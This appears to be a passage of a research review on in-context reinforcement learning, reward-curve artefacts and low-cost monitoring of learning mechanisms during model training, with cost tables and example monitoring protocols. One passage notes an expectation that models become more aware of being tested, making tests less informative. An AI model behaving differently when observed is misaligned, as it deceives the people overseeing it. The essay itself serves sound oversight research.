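The research that most directly studies learning within an episode is called in-context reinforcement learning. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes two ways to train such agents. One is to have the agent imitate examples of learning, so it is unsurprising that it learns. The other is to train on reward or value prediction alone, as with the 2016 recurrent agents, and it is less obvious why this should produce a learning procedure.

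Algorithm Distillation, which Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses imitation. Developers first train many ordinary agents on one task each and record their progress from clumsy early attempts to good late ones. They then train a transformer to predict each action from everything before it. Because later actions are better than earlier ones, the transformer has to reproduce the improvement. Given a new task, it improves on its own earlier attempts. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) found that records from one demonstrator whose actions become steadily less noisy can replace real learning records.

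In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training is easier when a version of the induction head is built in rather than learned. Their heads find earlier points where the last few states, or the last few combinations of action, reward and state, were the same as now, and pass on information about what came next.

In one environment, the agent had to find an invisible target on a 9 by 9 grid. Zisman and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen settings and counted how many it took to find one that worked well on new targets. With 60 training targets and 1,000 learning records, it took just over 20 with the built-in heads and more than 400 without. In a harder task that required finding a key and then a door, the built-in heads reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 27. Neither version generalised from only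 ten training targets.

These results suggest that finding repeated patterns is a bottleneck for agents as well as language models. But Zisman and colleagues stopped every run after 10,000 updates and compared the best results, so their comparison does not show when adaptation appeared or how abruptly.

### Mechanisms that a search for induction heads would miss

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to choose the best next move in an unfamiliar maze, given a record of someone else's exploration. On small grids, it earned close to the maximum reward after seeing the reward's location once. When the record showed a roundabout route, the model took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

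Textbook reinforcement-learning methods either store a value for each action or build a map and plan a route with it. Fang and Rajan found that the transformer did neither in the standard form. It stored intermediate results in its memory as it read the record, then retrieved them when it had to choose. Someone looking for a known algorithm, or only for induction heads, could wrongly conclude that no learning mechanism had formed. Fang and Rajan analysed the best of five trained models and did not set out to explain how the mechanism developed during training.

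Wang, Chandra and Zhang studied a simpler problem that allows a proof. Their transformer has to predict the total future reward from each state, with later rewards discounted. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method for this, repeatedly moves a state's estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If a state always leads back to itself, each step earns 1, and the discount is 0.5, the state's true value is 2. Successive full updates move the estimate from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and then 1.875.

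With suitable weights, each layer of their transformer performs one such update, so stacking layers replaces repeated practice. They proved that these weights are among those that minimize training loss. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, obtained a similar result for a single layer that writes out intermediate steps. Each step performs one update and shrinks the error by a roughly constant factor, until the limited record prevents further progress.

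These proofs identify good final weights, but they do not show that training reaches them or whether the last part of training is abrupt. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) also analyses the path the weights take during training. In its setting, the best solutions form a line instead of a single point. Weights can move along this line without changing the loss, so a change in the weights alone would be weak evidence that a new ability had formed.

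### Few curves show adaptation itself

To answer this question directly, researchers would have to plot within-episode improvement at successive checkpoints, but few have published such curves. Most studies report how well agents adapt once training has ended. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, for example, plots the Adaptive Agent's score against the number of trials it received, which shows how the agent improves across trials but not when it acquired that ability during training.

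The same gap appears in recent work on language models. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on five games, including Wordle and Minesweeper. The model had three attempts at each instance of a game, kept the record of earlier attempts in its input, and received reward for every success. They then tested it on two unseen games. The table compares its success on the third attempt with that of the original model and a model trained on the same games with reward for a single attempt.

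| Game | Original model | Trained on single attempts | Trained on three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The model trained on three attempts improved with each attempt, while the one trained on single attempts soon levelled off or got worse. The single-attempt model's result on Maze was still twice the original model's, so success can double without much learning between attempts.

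Training lasted only 100 updates. Lin and colleagues report results from the last checkpoint or, when comparing model sizes, from the best one, so we can't tell whether the change was sudden or gradual. They also started from a language model that could already learn from its input to some extent. Training may have strengthened an existing mechanism and directed it towards exploration, so there may have been no new mechanism to detect.

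*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied a transformer trained without rewards to predict sequences of measurements from linear systems, in which each state is a fixed linear function of the one before. Its ability to work out the first system in a sequence improved gradually during training, while its ability to recall a system seen earlier in the sequence appeared suddenly, later in the same run. In reinforcement-learning agents, one part of adaptation may also form gradually and another abruptly, but confirming this would require measuring both.

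### Why reward curves make poor detectors

Reward is the only measure that every developer of such agents already has, but reward curves plateau and jump for reasons unrelated to learning within an episode.

One reason is that an agent's behaviour determines its training data. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, show the effect in a problem with two situations and two actions, where each situation has a different correct action. Suppose the agent chooses correctly with probability p in one situation and q in the other. Because the two situations share some of the network's weights, learning one interferes with learning the other, and p changes at the rate

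2p²(1 − p)² − p(1 − p) × q(1 − q).

When p and q are both 0.5, the rate is 0.0625. When p is 0.01 and q is 0.99, it is about 0.0001, roughly 640 times lower. An agent that has mastered one situation but almost never succeeds in the other gets hardly any reward to learn from, so its performance plateaus until it starts to succeed more often.

If the agent is told the correct action instead, p rises about 200 times as fast at the same point, and Schaul and colleagues proved that this version has no plateaus. The plateaus also largely disappeared when they gave each situation its own weights or collected data by choosing actions at random. With eight situations, agents crossed several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. Such a series of plateaus can therefore come from how an agent collects its data, without any memory or within-episode learning.

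The same effect may have contributed to the plateaus in the gridworld, because Elliott and colleagues also trained their agents on data from the agents' own behaviour. That effect alone gives no reason to expect the LLC to rise at each switch, so the LLC measurements are better evidence for their theory than the plateaus are.

Luck in exploration also produces jumps in reward. Suppose an untrained agent reaches a distant reward by accident in one episode out of 10,000, and learns quickly from then on. The average wait is 10,000 episodes, but 10% of runs will succeed within about 1,050 and another 10% will need more than 23,000. The reward curves of identical agents would then jump at very different times, and each jump would show that the agent had found the reward in one task, not that it had gained a new ability to learn.

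Curricula distort the reward curve in the other direction, by hiding improvement. The automatic randomisation that Akkaya and colleagues used for the robot hand makes the environments harder as the agent improves, so average reward can stay level, or even fall, while the agent learns to handle a much wider range of conditions. If a developer suddenly added easier environments, average reward would jump even if the agent had not improved. Regret corrects for difficulty because it compares the agent with the best possible result, but Elliott and colleagues could calculate it exactly only because their gridworld has so few states.

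Opponents cause a similar problem. An agent that plays against its latest self wins about half of its decisive games however strong it becomes. A 200-point gain on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength, would raise its expected score against a fixed opponent from 50% to 76%, but its win rate in self-play would stay at about 50%. If developers replaced the opponent with a weaker one, the win rate would jump even though the agent had stayed the same.

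Finally, an agent can begin to learn within an episode without any change in its total reward. An agent that succeeds on 50% of its first, second and third attempts has the same average as one that succeeds on 40%, 50% and 60%, but only the second agent improves with experience. Lin and colleagues saw a related pattern in their largest model (14 billion parameters). Its success rate rose most on the third attempt, but on the first attempt it sometimes succeeded less often than smaller models. They suggest that larger models use more of the early attempts to gather information.

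## Can developers monitor these signals routinely?

Developers can log the less compute-intensive signals throughout a language model's training run, using about a thousandth as much compute as the training itself. Confirming that a mechanism has formed takes more compute, and measures that don't presuppose a particular mechanism can take more than training does. Game-playing agents are harder to monitor because no formula predicts when to look for a change. Laboratories have begun to publish their loss records, but apparently none has published a record of a mechanism tracked during a large training run.

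### What each measure costs

Running a model on a text takes about a third of the compute of training on it, so the table gives the compute for each measurement in training steps. The figures are for one checkpoint of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has 128 attention heads and trains for 143,000 steps of 2.1 million tokens each. The adaptation score row is for the game-playing agent described later.

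| Measure | What developers must run | Rough cost per checkpoint | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Nothing extra | None | Changes that affect a large share of tokens |
| ICL score | 10,000 texts of 512 tokens | 0.8 steps | A jump in the use of context, mostly from copying |
| Prefix-matching score | Ten random sequences of 100 tokens | Under 0.001 steps | Induction heads, in models with attention |
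| Few-shot tests on unseen tasks | 6,000 prompts of about 500 tokens | 0.5 steps | Learning from examples, in the families of task tested |
| Adaptation score | 800 environments, three attempts each | As many moves as 1.2 training updates | Improvement within an episode, whatever the mechanism |
| Full head ablation | The ICL texts again for each head | 100 steps | Heads that the model's predictions depend on |
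| LLC | 4,000 sampling steps | 4,000 steps | Large changes in structure, including unfamiliar ones |

Measuring the in-context learning (ICL) score at all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take 0.09% of the training run's compute. Full ablations would take about 11%, and estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) would take more than 400%.

The figure of 10,000 texts comes from Olsson and colleagues. The same pass also gives the loss on held-out text and the per-token losses. Using fewer texts saves little and adds noise, because the score uses only two tokens from each. If the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 4 nats across texts, the standard error is 0.04 nats with 10,000 texts and 0.13 with 1,000, which is large compared with a jump of about 0.3. Reusing the same texts at every checkpoint cancels some of the noise, and averaging over neighbouring positions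 reduces it further without running the model on more text.

A full set of ablations takes much more compute in large models. Olsson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this compute grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, assuming that the number of heads grows as the cube root of model size. The rise seems steeper in their own models. Their model with 13 million parameters has 32 heads and the one with 13 billion has 1,600, a 50-fold increase where the cube root would give a tenfold one. With that increase, the power is about 1.57.

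If developers make a model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text, training takes 100 times as much compute, while a full set of ablations takes 21 to 37 times as much. Developers can also split ablations into many small jobs for single graphics processors, and Olsson and colleagues could often run them on spare capacity.

These figures don't include the time people need to design tasks the model has not seen and to examine each alarm. Engineers may also need a separate program to compute the prefix-matching score, because fast training software usually does not store attention shares.

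### Checkpoint spacing

Most public checkpoints come too late or too far apart to show induction heads forming. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia model family, reports that the developers retrained all the models after a preliminary release, partly to improve the settings. They also added early checkpoints at training steps that are powers of two.

Even this schedule gives only four checkpoints around the change, at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000 (roughly 0.5, 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens). The predicted start falls between the first two.

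Other model families have larger gaps between checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues could not use OLMo because its first saved checkpoint came at about 4 billion tokens, probably after induction heads had formed. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which needed many checkpoints around step 1,000, reports that Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000 and that SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens. OLMo-2 does have some checkpoints before step 1,000.

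Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide the change. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which models acquire skills, using checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. That spacing may be close enough for skills that develop late, but induction heads would form entirely within the first interval.

The loss curve cannot always fill such a gap. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) found that the public loss log of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model starts at step 2,001, and that the two smallest Pythia models have no public loss log.

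Widening the intervals as training proceeds gives better coverage for the same storage. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), the number of steps between checkpoints rises steadily with the training step t:

s(t) = 100 + (25,000 − 100) × t / 1,000,000.

The first checkpoints after the start come at steps 101 and 205, and the last at step 981,536. This schedule produces 222 checkpoints, about 50 of them in the first 1% of training. Saving every 100 steps throughout would produce 10,000 checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues used a similar idea for their models, saving 30 checkpoints between 250,000 and 1 billion tokens.

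Developers need to save checkpoints immediately before and after any planned change to a training run. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* added layers to models during training and distinguished the checkpoint just before each addition from the one just after it, before any further training. Comparing the two separates the immediate effect of the new layers from what the model learned afterwards.

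Computing scores during the run would remove most of the storage problem. The weights of a one-billion-parameter model take about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while one score for each of its 128 heads takes about 500 bytes. Developers could record the scores every few steps and react while the change was still happening. But a log contains only the measures chosen in advance. Developers would still need checkpoints for ablations, restarts and questions that nobody thought of at the time.

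### Monitoring a language-model run

A workable protocol for a one-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings has five steps. The thresholds are examples that a developer would need to adjust on small models first.

1. Predict the window. The timing formula gives a start at about step 391. Allowing for errors in the formula and for the length of the change, the developer watches steps 150 to 2,500 most closely.
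2. Log cheap scores densely. In that window, the training program records every head's prefix-matching score every ten steps, and the held-out loss and ICL score every 50 steps. After that it records all of them every 1,000 steps until training ends. The total cost is about 150 training steps, or 0.1% of the run.
3. Save extra checkpoints on an alarm. An alarm comes only after a change has begun, so in the window the program saves the weights every 25 steps and keeps the latest eight copies. It raises an alarm if the best prefix-matching score exceeds 0.2 three times in a row, or if the ICL score rises by 0.1 while the loss at the 500th token falls. It then keeps those eight copies and all new ones for the next 500 steps.
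4. Confirm the mechanism. The developer ablates the five heads whose scores rose most and five random heads from the same layers, at one checkpoint before the rise and one after it. These 20 ablations cost about 16 steps. Repeating the first 2,500 steps with two more seeds would cost 5,000 steps, or 3.5% of the run, so it makes sense to try ablation first.
5. Test behaviour. The developer gives the model few-shot tasks with newly drawn random codes, and starts testing it with long inputs. The few-shot tests continue every 10,000 steps until the end of training, because function vector heads form much later than induction heads.

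A model of this size may well fail the few-shot tests throughout, as a slightly larger Pythia model did on Gao and Gao's task.

Before training a much larger model, the developer could try the first two steps on a small model with the same data, batch size and context length. If model size does not affect the timing, the small model should go through the change after about the same number of updates as the large one. The larger run would still need a wide window, because the evidence for large models is limited.

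### Monitoring a game-playing agent

Suppose a developer trains an agent to find targets in randomly generated mazes. The agent gets three attempts at each maze and keeps its memory between them. Training takes 20,000 updates, each based on a million moves. No formula predicts when such an agent will begin to adapt, so the developer has to log the adaptation score throughout training.

The training episodes provide a first estimate without extra tests, because they already include the reward from each attempt. But the mazes may get harder during training, and some training systems update the agent's weights in the middle of an episode. The developer therefore also tests the agent on a fixed set of mazes, with its weights frozen.

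With 800 mazes and a success rate near 50%, the difference in success rate between the first and third attempts has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, if the attempts are independent. Each attempt lasts up to 500 moves, so one test takes at most 1.2 million moves. Repeating it every 100 updates adds about 1.2% to the moves played in training.

The alarm goes off when success on the third attempt exceeds success on the first by more than 10 points in two tests in a row. The developer then saves extra checkpoints and repeats the test, wiping the agent's memory just before the third attempt. The results might look like this:

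| Update | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Third attempt after memory reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 31% | 30% | 32% | Not tested |
| 8,000 | 58% | 59% | 58% | Not tested |
| 12,000 | 57% | 68% | 74% | 58% |

Average success rises most between updates 4,000 and 8,000, but the agent does not yet improve between attempts. By update 12,000, it does, and resetting its memory removes that improvement. The developer should then also test the agent on mazes outside the training range.

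Confirming the timing with other seeds takes a lot of compute here. Without a predicted window, each additional seed requires another full training run, and the recurrent agents described earlier varied greatly between runs. Training with several seeds is therefore practical mainly for small agents. If the agent uses attention, the developer can also log prefix-matching scores.

### What laboratories track now

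In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, the loss in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by this measure, which he calls log-perplexity, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Log-perplexity is another name for average next-token loss. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it measures prediction, not success at tasks.

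METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Each point on that curve is a different model, plotted by release date, so although the bend resembles a loss bump, it doesn't show what happened inside any one training run. It also doesn't identify the cause of the acceleration. One commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once.

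Anthropic published its pretraining loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss also leaves out the later reinforcement-learning stage. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

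Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. For example, a passage with a total loss of 120 nats averages 1.2 nats per token if it is split into 100 tokens, but 0.8 if it is split into 150. This does not affect monitoring within one run, where the tokenizer stays the same.

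Training reports cover more than loss, including the spikes and benchmark scores described earlier. Microsoft AI (2026) plots the performance of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 during reinforcement learning. These records can show instability or improving behaviour, but none tracks whether a learning mechanism is forming.

The tracking of mechanisms is still mostly a research activity, done on saved checkpoints. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), for example, uses sparse autoencoders to follow features inside Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Training an autoencoder from scratch for every checkpoint would take a lot of compute, so the method starts each one from the weights of the previous one. Each later autoencoder then needs at most a twentieth of the training tokens used for the first.

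No laboratory appears to have published prefix-matching scores, or a comparable measure of a mechanism, from the training of a frontier model. Laboratories may track them privately. Anthropic has had the methods since at least 2022, when Kaplan co-authored the induction-head study.

### Is routine monitoring worth it?

Developers could rely on direct capability tests instead. Induction heads form so reliably and so early in ordinary language models that developers would learn little from an alarm. Short few-shot tests measure the ability itself, and they take about as much compute as the ICL score, so developers can run them at every checkpoint. Before Anthropic published its loss curve, it had said it preferred capability tests, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

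But direct tests find only the abilities that someone has thought to test. Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim, expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". Across that range, the geometric mean probability that a model gives the correct token rises only from 49.7% to 50.7%. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of being tested, which could make their behaviour in tests less informative. Internal measurements may be less vulnerable to this, although nobody has shown that for the measures in the table.

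The argument from unknown abilities is a better reason to develop general measures such as the LLC than to log prefix-matching scores.

Scores that take little compute are more useful for deciding when to run tests that take a lot, such as those with very long inputs or agent tasks that last hours. If a set of tests uses as much compute as 500 training steps, running it every 1,000 steps would add 50% to the compute of the Pythia run. Running it at ten checkpoints would add 3.5%, and an alarm can help choose some of the ten. The others should follow a fixed schedule, because mechanisms can also form without setting off an alarm.

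Logging the low-compute scores takes about 0.1% of a run's compute, so it is worthwhile even if they only occasionally improve the timing of other tests. Routinely ablating every head is harder to justify, and the LLC is for now better suited to small models and a few selected checkpoints.
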